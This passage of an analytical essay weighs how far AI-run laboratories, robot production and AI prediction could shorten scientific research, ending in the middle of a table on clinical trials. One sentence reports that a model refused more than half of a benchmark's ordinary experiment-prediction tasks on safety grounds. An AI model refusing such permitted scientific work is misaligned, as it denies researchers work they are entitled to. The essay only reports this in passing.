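Self-driving laboratories are older than large language models. King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales built one called Adam to study yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain chemical reactions but not which genes coded for the enzymes responsible. Adam proposed candidate genes, grew strains that lacked them, and checked whether those strains grew differently, though it needed a technician to bring supplies and remove waste. The results, published in 2009, covered tests of 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes.

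The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix and heat the ingredients, an X-ray instrument shows what has formed, and software tries another recipe if the product is wrong. In 2023 its builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. But according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected. Critics, including chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, argued that the software had misread the X-ray patterns. For example, it could mistake a known compound, in which two metals are mixed at random, for a new one in which they are ordered.

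The robots had worked quickly and as intended. Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, credit the A-Lab with processing 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as people do. They also repeat the figure of 41 new materials without mentioning the dispute. The weak point was step 5, the analysis. An error there is worse in a closed loop than in an ordinary laboratory because the software chooses its next experiments based on the mistake.

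Experts disagree about how autonomous the A-Lab is. Wu and colleagues put both it and Adam on the fourth of five levels, where experiments need minimal human intervention. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts the A-Lab on the fifth and highest level, full autonomy. Neither rating is much evidence of whether the A-Lab's conclusions are right.

### What GPT-5 did at Ginkgo

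The best-documented recent example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company whose robotic laboratory in Boston runs experiments that customers specify in software. They worked on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The mixture contains DNA that encodes the protein, an extract of broken-up bacteria called lysate, and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. A small change to one ingredient can alter the best amount of another, so it is hard to find a cheap recipe by intuition.

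Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate holding 78 different mixtures in four copies plus controls. Robots filled the wells and usually incubated them for 20 hours. They then measured how brightly each well glowed, because the test protein is fluorescent. People did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests:

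| Part of the work | What GPT-5 and the machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing | Chose the protein and the aim of lowering its cost |
| Set-up | Converted each design into a robot run | Wrote every robot procedure and the program that checked designs |
| Design | Chose the mixtures and suggested more than 20 extra ingredients | Set the limits and bought the suggested ingredients that were on sale |
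| Supplies | Moved plates between instruments | Prepared, loaded and unloaded the ingredients |
| Awkward samples | Flagged inconsistent results between copies | Tested solutions by hand and reformulated those that dispensed badly |
| Interpretation | Analysed the data and wrote notebook entries | Checked its explanations and retested the best mixtures in tubes |

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the six rounds had fundamental flaws. In one, a unit-conversion error left every well with only two sugars. GPT-5 also proposed several ingredients that were important to the previous record's savings before it saw the paper reporting that record.

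Still, GPT-5 should not be credited with the whole 40% saving. The cost per gram depends on the price of a litre of mixture and how much protein it yields. Based on the published figures, the price fell from $1,676 to about $1,280 a litre and the yield rose from 2.4 to 3.04 grams, so the two changes contributed about equally. But roughly $330 of the $390 saved per litre came from Ginkgo's standard procedure, which used less lysate and DNA, the ingredients that made up over 90% of the earlier recipe's cost.

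GPT-5's main contribution was therefore to find mixtures that produced more protein from less lysate and DNA. People helped with this too, by improving the lysate and redesigning the DNA after the third round. At the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper reporting the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, but nobody can tell how much each change helped because they were all made at once.

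The timing is more encouraging for the fast forecast. The last three rounds took two months, although three 20-hour incubations take only two and a half days. Preparation, handling and queues must have taken up much of the rest. Some incubations lasted up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. With enough machines and nobody to wait for, the same three rounds might have taken a week or two. However, this is close to the best case in biology, because the protein appears within a day, while experiments on many living systems take far longer to produce results.

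The recipe also worked less broadly than the headline suggests. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine, and only six were plentiful enough to show up on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results have yet to be shown for other proteins, and that experienced operators are needed for practical details.

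### Which human jobs are going

Since then, other groups have automated some of the jobs that people did at Ginkgo. An AI agent described in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) writes laboratory procedures from ordinary language. It got 97% of them right on the first attempt, but in three simulated laboratories without physical problems such as spills and clogs. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent used a real instrument to compare oxidants, chemicals that drive a common type of reaction. It ordered measurements, noticed that some samples had not been transferred properly, and picked the best oxidant. An independent analysis of the data gave the same ranking.

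Noticing a failed transfer is an advance, because an AI that mistakes an empty well for a failed reaction will learn the wrong lesson. But the agent could not control the instrument directly or exceed limits that researchers had approved, and it did not prepare the samples. The developers chose this design because they think autonomy should come from defining where an agent may act instead of from giving it unrestricted control of the hardware.

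AI is therefore moving fastest into choosing experiments, writing procedures and interpreting results, because this work resembles computing. Automation of loading, cleaning and repair is further behind, because these tasks require a machine that can see what has gone wrong and handle objects in a cluttered room. A laboratory might run without scientists on most days before it can run without technicians.

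### Are AI scientists built for discovery?

At Ginkgo, people chose the goal and GPT-5 searched for a better way to reach it. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say they think this division of labour reflects the limits of current AI systems. They accept that AI can be autonomous in mathematics, where a proof checker reports errors within seconds. In the natural sciences, they argue, today's systems have four faults that larger models and better tools will not fix.

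They illustrate the faults with the search for solids that could replace the liquid inside lithium batteries. An AI may look for a material that conducts lithium well because software can score conductivity, even if the real obstacle is manufacturing. The AI has learned from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much laboratory know-how. Training it to give answers that people like has pushed it towards familiar ideas. The tests developers use mostly reward correct predictions, but research requires investigators to change course as results come in.

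Bisht and colleagues tested the point about familiar ideas by asking 12 models from four companies to suggest hypotheses that would extend 102 recent papers. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For materials science, repeated answers from the same model scored 0.72, and answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar, at 0.64. Ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and asking ten different models raised this only to 3.6.

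This seriously weakens the argument that AI will speed up science by running thousands of projects at once. If the AIs generate similar ideas, many of those projects will test the same one. But the experiment compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether ten human experts would have come up with more than 3.6 ideas.

Evidence of how AI agents behave in practice is more worrying for self-driving laboratories, because an agent that ignores results gains little from getting them quickly. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 runs in which agents ignored evidence 68% of the time and revised a belief after it was refuted only 26% of the time.

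Their argument about missing failures is weaker, because it applies only to an AI that learns solely from published papers. An AI with a laboratory records every failure automatically. Ginkgo's robots produced almost 150,000 data points in six months, and most of the mixtures were worse than the best one. Bisht and colleagues themselves describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments predicted the conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. More physical autonomy would supply more data on failed experiments.

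It would do less to help an AI choose what is worth studying. Bisht and colleagues want developers to train AI on public reviews of research proposals, and to have AI scientists register their hypotheses before testing them. Their paper is best read as a criticism of how companies build AI scientists today, since they don't think autonomous AI scientists are impossible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a handful of successful demonstrations cannot show how often rare accidents would happen. Nobody will know that until autonomous laboratories have run for much longer.

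### Buying experiments as a service

An AI does not need its own laboratory if it can order experiments from someone else's. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a market in which AI agents produce ideas and pay separate laboratories to test them. Drug companies already buy experiments from contract research organisations, and the proposal would extend this practice to AI customers.

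An agent would begin by registering its idea, to prove that it had the idea first. Other agents would then bet on whether the idea was sound, which would help laboratories decide what to test. A laboratory would license the idea and run the experiment, and a successful result would trigger an automatic payment to the agent that proposed the idea. This system would be vulnerable to fraud, because a payment program cannot verify that an experiment took place. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that instruments should cryptographically sign their raw measurements so that nobody could alter them afterwards.

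A test system called *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) has the interface that such a market would need. An agent sends an order, and the laboratory service turns it into a job or rejects it if it breaks the rules. The service records every experiment in a log that the agent cannot edit. For now, the measurements come from old data or a computer model, and the connection to a physical laboratory is only planned.

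Selling experiments could make it worthwhile to automate the rarely used procedures that Carroll described, because a company with hundreds of customers might run the same procedure every day. A common interface could also reduce the time spent coordinating work between laboratories. Shin and colleagues say that a search for a new material can involve more than ten facilities and months of manual coordination. An AI agent could do most of that coordination without any physical autonomy.

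The arrangement makes it harder to find an unexpected cause when an experiment goes wrong. A customer who receives only a file of measurements could hardly have found the rubber gasket that took Sam Rodriques six months to trace in his own laboratory. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that research often moves back and forth between ideas and experiments, which makes it harder to divide between two parties.

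A market can allocate instruments better and raise the price of busy ones, which gives investors a reason to build more, but it doesn't create instruments itself. Until investors build more, Tomašev and colleagues warn, generating ideas automatically will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". The pace of experimental science would then depend on how quickly the world can build laboratories.

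### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) imagines AI rapidly expanding the world's capacity to make physical things, including the equipment for experiments. It divides the process into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** People still do the manual work. They might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch and advise each of them in real time, while other AIs reorganise whole factories.
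- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the workers and can build more robots, so the number of robots grows faster as it gets larger.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build copies of themselves and other products. Forethought expects these to double fastest, because small things take less time to build.

The first stage matters most for the near future because it requires no new robots. Forethought estimates that it would raise physical output about tenfold. AI advice might roughly double output by making the average worker as productive as the best. Better management might triple it by bringing the average firm up to the level of the top firms. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could move to manual work, roughly doubling the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

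The multiplication probably counts some gains twice. The top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so a firm whose workers had already improved would gain less than threefold from better management. Top firms may also have newer machines, which other firms cannot get from advice. And twice as many workers will not make twice as many goods if they share the same equipment. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note and says it is unsure of the figures.

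A laboratory's gain would depend on what was scarce. An AI watching through a technician's camera could prevent many ruined experiments, and a former accountant could learn to load plates. But if every microscope were already in use, the extra worker would not increase the number of experiments.

Once robots can do all physical work, Forethought expects their number to double in about a year at first. It bases this partly on comparing the value American factories add in a year with the value of their equipment. The doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. The analogy shows that such speeds are possible in nature, but not that engineers could match them with machines capable of making everything in a modern economy.

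### Binder's yearly doubling

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes a much more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, even without new technology beyond the AI itself.

Binder works from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other industry, and from companion tables that show how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. If robots do all the work, the only limit in this model is how quickly machines can make more machines. Suppose that each year, $100 of machinery could replace whatever wore out and produce another $79 of machinery. If the new machines started work as soon as they were finished, the stock would double in about ten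 and a half months. Binder does this calculation for about 400 industries at once and finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

A longer version of the analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the complications one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into the economy's doubling time in months.

| What the calculation includes | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime | Factories never stop |
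|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 11 | 7 |
| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Plus delays in building and installation | 14 | 9 |
| Plus output that people consume | 26 | 15 |

The headline figure of about a year comes from the fourth row, which assumes that people reinvest everything the economy produces. If they consumed a plausible share, doubling would take between one and just over two years. Even that would be much faster than today, when physical output takes decades to double.

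These figures are for an economy already reorganised for growth. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, up from about 1% today, and construction about 20%, up from 5%. Binder thinks that today's economy would take several years to double its overall production for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and two more to double again. Little would be left for science during this period, because investors would be competing for the same machine tools and construction workers.

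A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the most useful objection, that the supply of advanced computer chips might hold everything else back. Binder replied that chip-making needs only a small share of the economy's equipment, and that the industry could compensate for long delivery times by expanding. He conceded that he could be missing a bottleneck because it was hidden inside a larger sector. The reader answered that money might not speed up such a complex industry.

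Components other than chips could also be hidden bottlenecks. The tables measure everything in dollars, but a part that costs very little can still stop a production line. The tables are therefore good evidence that there would be enough steel and electricity for rapid growth, but much weaker evidence that every specialised component would arrive on time.

### What it takes to build a million robots

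Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looked for such components. In this study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, they considered what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as possible. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

Building new factories would cause the first delay, because output could not rise much above its present trend until they opened. In China, a company that is rushing can build one in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though converting an existing car factory can take as little as 6 months.

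The second delay would come from precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly and with force. The design in the study needs 6 reducers of one type and 4 of another, and the world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year. Even if humanoid makers bought all of them, they could build only about 500,000 robots a year. That is about 30 times as many as in 2025, but far fewer than the billions of people who do physical work. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far more plentiful.

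Reducers are easier to make than chips because they don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision, so Denain and Rivière expect the limit to rise. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Robots with dexterous hands, which many laboratory jobs would need, could each require three times as many reducers.

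The study mostly covers an earlier period than Binder's forecast, so the two conflict less than they seem to. It assumes that human managers and workers run the factories, and it leaves out robots that build other robots. Binder's yearly doubling begins after machines have taken over that work. For the transition, he expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is above Epoch AI's central range, though not far above it. Both analyses therefore imply a wait of several years between an AI that could run a factory and an economy full of robots.

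Science might not have to wait that long. The world had roughly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, so even three million robots a year could transform laboratories if laboratories got them first. Laboratories would be competing with warehouses and factories for the robots, but a drug company could afford to outbid most warehouses. Many laboratory tasks also don't need a humanoid. Ginkgo's system, for example, moves samples with ordinary robot arms and a track.

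### Why a collider would still take years

Average growth rates are a poor guide to the largest scientific instruments. Tomašev and colleagues cite the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva as a facility that takes years to build and that physicists then compete to use. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, approved the collider in December 1994 and first sent a beam around it in September 2008, almost 14 years later, even though the 27-kilometre tunnel already existed. Nine days after that first beam, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused damage that shut the machine down for more than a year.

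Accidents like this help explain why *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* rejects full autonomy for large shared facilities, while accepting it as a goal for laboratories that own their equipment. A robot that drops a vial loses one sample, but an error at a national facility can destroy equipment that hundreds of other teams depend on. The paper favors systems that run experiments under human supervision. A more reliable AI would weaken this argument, but it would first need a long record of safe operation at such facilities, and nobody wants to risk the equipment to establish that record.

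How far autonomy could shorten construction depends on what took the 14 years. More factories could have made the collider's 1,232 main magnets sooner, and AI could have designed and tested many parts at once. CERN also had to spread the cost over many annual budgets because of a decision by its member governments, not a shortage of skill. Other steps have to happen in order. Engineers cannot test the complete ring until they have installed the magnets and cooled them almost to absolute zero, and the cooling takes weeks.

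*The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robots working around the clock might build a factory in three to six months instead of one to two years, not counting permits. If robots could also build a collider four times faster, it would take about three and a half years, though nobody has shown that this is possible for a machine so much more complicated than a factory. In that time, an economy that doubled every 14 months would grow eightfold. It could afford to build eight colliders at once, but physicists would still wait three and a half years for the first one.

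## Whether experiments can be shortened, replaced or run side by side

Even if every laboratory anyone wanted already existed, never broke down and needed nobody's permission, research would still take time, because some experiments are inherently slow and some can't start until others have finished. More laboratories would always raise throughput (the number of experiments finished each year), but they would reduce delay (the time between asking a question and getting the answer) only where researchers had been waiting for a laboratory.

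### Ten years or nine months

Suppose a researcher wants a drug that slows ageing in mice. She gives the animals a first version, waits two years to see how long they live, improves the drug based on the result, and tries again. If she needs five versions, the studies take ten years. A million laboratories working the same way could develop a million drugs, but each drug would still take ten years.

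Now suppose a blood marker shows after eight weeks whether a treatment is slowing ageing. Five successive studies then take 40 weeks, or about nine months. The mice still age at the same rate, but the researcher measures something that changes sooner. Such a marker is called a surrogate endpoint. It saves time only if it is valid, meaning that a treatment's effect on the marker reliably predicts its effect on lifespan.

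To find out whether it is valid, somebody has to run the slow study at least once. One large study might be enough. Researchers could give 50 treatments to 50 groups of mice, measure the marker after eight weeks, wait for the animals to die, and check whether the treatments that improved the marker most also lengthened life most. Other work can go on during the wait:

| Plan | Total time |
|---|---|
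| Five lifespan studies in a row | 10 years |
| Five marker studies in a row, with a marker already known to be valid | 9 months |
| Validate the marker, then run five marker studies | 2.8 years |
| Validate the marker, run five marker studies, then test the final drug on lifespan | 4.8 years |
| Run the marker studies during the validation, then test the final drug on lifespan | 2.8 years |

The last plan is risky because the researcher might learn after two years that her marker was worthless. An AI that could run studies cheaply could take such risks more easily. But any plan that ends by testing the final drug's effect on lifespan takes at least two years.

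### Why a good marker can mislead

A marker that tracks ageing in untreated animals can fail if a drug changes the marker without changing the ageing. Similarly, grey hair is a fair guide to age, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer.

In a well-known example from medicine, doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because those heartbeats predict death. A trial of about 1,500 patients then tested two of the drugs by counting deaths. There were 63 deaths among patients taking either drug and 26 in a placebo group of almost the same size.

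The best-known markers of ageing are epigenetic clocks. Most are simple models that predict an outcome, such as age in years, from the pattern of chemical tags on a person's DNA. The blogger behind Nintil took such a test and was impressed that a blood sample could reveal a person's age to within a year. But the results also included a "telomere age" of 17 and another biological age of about 32. Accuracy about calendar age is also the wrong goal for testing drugs, because a clock that always gave a person's calendar age would give the same reading whether or not a drug had worked.

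Amodei therefore asks for markers of ageing that are "non-Goodhart-able". The term refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people aim at it. A fast AI would make this problem worse because it could test so many drugs against the marker. Suppose it screens 10,000 candidates, of which 100 slow ageing and 500 only change the marker. All 600 look like successes, but five out of six don't slow ageing. Perfect laboratories could put all 600 through a lifespan study at the same time, but that would take another two years.

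A marker may also need validating again for each new kind of drug, and again in people, whose lifespans take decades to measure.

### Choosing better experiments

Researchers can also save time by choosing experiments well, so that they need fewer rounds. Suppose 1,000 explanations are equally likely and each experiment has a yes-or-no answer. The best experiments halve the list each time, so ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A researcher whose experiments rule out only a quarter of the list each time needs about 24. But even a perfect researcher can't be sure of finishing in fewer than ten experiments of this kind. That would take experiments with more possible outcomes, such as reading thousands of genes at once.

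*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of judgement in AI research. On eight problems, the model under test proposed experiments, a second AI wrote and ran the code, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Human experts worked under the same conditions, with 40 hours on a single AI chip and one experiment at a time. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months.

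Because the experiments ran one after another, this reduces delay as well as cost. At the same ratio, the ten years of mouse studies would shrink to a little over four. But nobody has shown that the ratio holds in biology, and the tasks favoured AI because they gave quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

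They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found that none had a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. The models got ahead by tuning and combining known methods well, which would help less with a problem that needs a new idea.

### Running many at once

A researcher who can list the ten yes-or-no questions in advance can ask them all in one round. Even when each study depends on the last, enough laboratories could in principle try every path at once. If each of the first four mouse studies could lead to ten different next versions of the drug, there would be 10,000 possible final versions. A laboratory could test them all in two years, using 50 mice for each version, or half a million in total.

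Even in this best case for brute force, a drug that needed ten rounds instead of five would have a billion possible final versions, and testing them all would take 50 billion mice. Brute force also requires someone to name all the options beforehand, but a good next step often comes from an unexpected result.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, still expects biology to go this way. He writes that drugs now close to the market came from brute-force analysis of huge datasets instead of elegant hypotheses, and he predicts that robots will soon handle mice and slice tissue around the clock. His opinion column draws on a week of meetings with people in biotechnology, so it is better evidence of what the industry hopes for than of what will work.

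Biology has already had one large rise in throughput. According to an essay by Markov Bio, the price of reading DNA fell almost a hundredfold in the 12 years to 2022. Researchers profiled 50,000 worm cells at once in 2017 and four million human cells in 2020. Medical progress did not speed up to match. Markov Bio blames researchers' insistence on mechanisms that people can understand, and it recommends large machine-learning models designed directly for controlling cells. That may be right, but reading more cells also doesn't make a drug's effect on a patient appear sooner.

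A search that scores every result on one number can also miss accidental discoveries. One sceptic of autonomous laboratories imagines robots that alter bacteria to make more of a useful chemical. One altered gene produces a powerful new antibiotic, which kills the bacteria, so the software records a yield of zero and moves on to the next experiment. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because he wondered what had killed the bacteria on his plate. An AI could do the same if its designers rewarded it for investigating surprises.

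### AlphaFold and the simulated cell

AlphaFold is the best example of computation replacing experiments. Measuring the shape of one protein can take a laboratory months or years. By 2022 Google DeepMind had published predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as experimenters had measured.

The program replaced a vast number of future measurements, but it learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured and added to a public archive over about fifty years, starting in 1971. It also used databases of protein sequences from many species, because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together as the protein evolves.

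Other fields may not have to wait fifty years. Those measurements took decades because people had to make them with scarce equipment, and perfect laboratories could have made most of them at the same time. The equivalent for ageing would be an archive of how thousands of treatments affect lifespan. Enough laboratories could create one in two years, and an AI might then predict the results of many later studies without anyone running them. This is probably the most promising way around the ten-year wait, because laboratories can buy the capacity to run more experiments at once, which would shorten the delay.

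Such predictions would be least reliable for treatments unlike any in the archive. Researchers already face this problem with virtual cells, which are models that predict how a cell responds when someone switches off a gene or adds a drug. Both *VCBench* (2026) and *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) note that very simple models can match the complex ones. This is partly because a model can score well on some common measures by predicting the response that all treatments share, which doesn't help in choosing between them. Complex models sometimes do better than simple ones on scores that focus on individual treatments.

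A type of cell is hardest to simulate when nobody has yet measured any of its responses, which is also when a simulation would save the most work. McCarty points out that even *E. coli*, the microbe biologists have studied most, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows. A simulation would have to leave those functions out or guess them.

### How well AI predicts results today

General-purpose AI can also predict a result by reading about the subject and running whatever calculations seem useful. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of real laboratory experiments and asked them to rank the conditions by outcome. One task was to say which of 13 additives would give a chemical reaction its highest yield. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

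Opus 5.5 scored highest on published experiments, at 0.478, but it refused more than half of the tasks on safety grounds. The best score among models that attempted every task was 0.43. The agents typically put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. These tasks were harder than average, because Tu and colleagues left out simple trends and chose most of the tasks partly for difficulty. They also used 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, which no model could have read about. On these, 12 of the 13 set-ups beat chance.

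Success depended heavily on what the experiment measured. Every set-up ranked one set of battery electrolytes almost perfectly by electrical conductivity, but none scored above 0.07 on how wide a range of voltages the same liquids could withstand. GPT-6 Astra scored no better at its highest effort setting, though it ran almost five times as long. The agents' answers also matched one another more closely than they matched the measurements, so a vote among the agents would repeat many of the same mistakes.

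To skip an experiment safely, a researcher has to know which predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly and human experts about 20%, but the experts were better at judging which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% regardless of how confident they said they were. These models were older than those Tu and colleagues used, so this weakness may have shrunk.

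AI predicts results better in fields where it has more information. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change to a machine-learning program would help or hurt. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the size of the effect. They estimate that running only its top-ranked idea would capture about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. They conclude that such predictions can help decide which experiments to run but can't yet replace them.

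In social science, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as good as human forecasters. But *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlations were low for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. Survey experiments are already quick and cheap, so the experiments AI currently predicts best are also the ones where it saves the least time.

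A plausible explanation is also easier to produce than a correct forecast. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism behind a future advance from effectively four options 79% of the time. It was right only 49% of the time when asked whether an advance would happen, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

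Predictions are improving, at least in machine learning. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had closed half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. No comparable trend exists yet for laboratory biology.

### Organoids in place of animals

Organoids, small three-dimensional tissues grown from human cells in the laboratory, are a physical substitute for animals and can be quicker to use. Buntz (2024), in *Robots run the lab, biologists design the experiments*, interviewed Ari Gesher of Parallel Bio, which tests drugs on miniature versions of the human immune system. Organoids from a single donor let researchers repeat an experiment on nearly identical biology, and human tissue may be a better guide than a mouse to how a patient would respond to a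 drug. Gesher said robots could complete a large study in three months and expected a "wholesale migration" away from animals.

He has a product to sell, and organoids have well-known weaknesses. They vary from one to the next and often lack blood vessels and immune cells. Tests on organoids might show within weeks that a drug harms human tissue, but they can't show that a drug lengthens life, because ageing involves a heart, a brain and an immune system that affect one another as they wear out.

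In December 2022, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 ended the US requirement to test drugs on animals before trials in people. The law allowed alternatives but did not ban animal tests, and developers still needed evidence that an alternative worked. In April 2025, the Food and Drug Administration published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs, so they were evidently still the norm more than two years after the law changed. Organoids have mostly supplemented animal tests so far, partly because an organoid test, like an ageing marker, has to be validated by comparing its predictions with what happened in animals or patients.

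### What existing data cannot settle

Some results would be impossible for any mind to work out from today's data alone. One reason is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather, where detailed forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than the historical average for that place and date.

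Better instruments can't remove this limit, because quantum physics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. An atom-sized error that doubled every day would be 1,000 kilometres across after about 53 days, however intelligent the forecaster.

Chaos is less of an obstacle to science than this suggests, because researchers often want to know an average rather than an individual outcome. They can learn whether a drug lengthens life in mice without predicting when each mouse will die. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, although in more complicated systems even the statistics can change unpredictably.

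The answers to other questions follow from known laws but take too long to calculate. An exact description of *n* interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, generally needs 2ⁿ numbers, so each extra particle doubles the count. For 300 particles, the count exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations that work well for many molecules, and a more capable AI would find more. Quantum computers may handle some of the remaining cases. Where no good approximation exists, it is quicker to make the material and measure it.

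Two theories can fit all the existing data equally well, as in Amodei's example of particle physics. A more intelligent AI might think of a cheap experiment that could distinguish between them, but someone would still have to run it.

### How few experiments could be enough?

The boldest claim on the other side is that a sufficiently capable mind would need almost no experiments. One widely discussed science-fiction story includes the claim that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The argument is that a yes-or-no observation can at best halve the number of possible theories, and that people fall far short of this limit. A few images contain millions of such observations, while one defender of the claim guesses that the equations of general relativity would fit into less than a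 kilobyte of computer code.

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that most of those observations are redundant. Once twenty frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. Two apples falling side by side seem to count against Newton's law that masses attract each other, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If they were half a metre apart, their mutual gravity would move each one about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, and a light breeze would push them billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the 18th century, Henry Cavendish needed very heavy balls, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

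Another reader pointed out that a theory of the video must describe the camera and the planet as well as gravity, and that the camera and planet are far more complicated than the laws of physics. An ideal reasoner might therefore prefer a wrong law if it allowed a simpler description of the camera.

titotal's reply is convincing about confirming a theory, but the story claims only that the AI would have general relativity under consideration. History gives that weaker claim some support. Einstein arrived at general relativity in 1915 largely by reasoning, with a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit as his main check. Astronomers then had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test his prediction that the Sun bends starlight.

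Fundamental physics is also the field where the claim is most plausible, because its laws are few and short. Much of biology results from evolutionary accidents, and no elegant principle predicts what each of *E. coli*'s genes does. As titotal acknowledges, an AI would have far more data than three frames of video. It might find many answers in data people have already collected. In the mouse example, an AI that guessed the right drug the first time would need one lifespan study instead of five, and would finish in two years instead of ten.

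## Clinical trials as the hardest test

Even if an AI found a drug that worked in mice on its first attempt, no one would yet know whether the drug helped people. Most countries forbid companies to sell a drug until clinical trials have tested whether it does. The wait is therefore partly a legal requirement and partly the time needed to find out whether the drug works in people.

From 1938 to 1962, a company had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe, and could normally start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Congress then required evidence that drugs work, including those already on sale. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed more than 3,000 of these older products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. The earlier rules had brought them to patients sooner without speeding up the discovery that they didn't work.

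### Where the ten years go

The table's average durations for 2011–2020 come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, and its success rates for the same years come from BIO, an American trade group. The typical sizes of the first two phases come from *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery*.

| Stage | Main question | Usual number of people | Average duration | Share that succeed |
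|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | What dose is safe enough to continue with? | 20–80 | 2.3 years | 52% |
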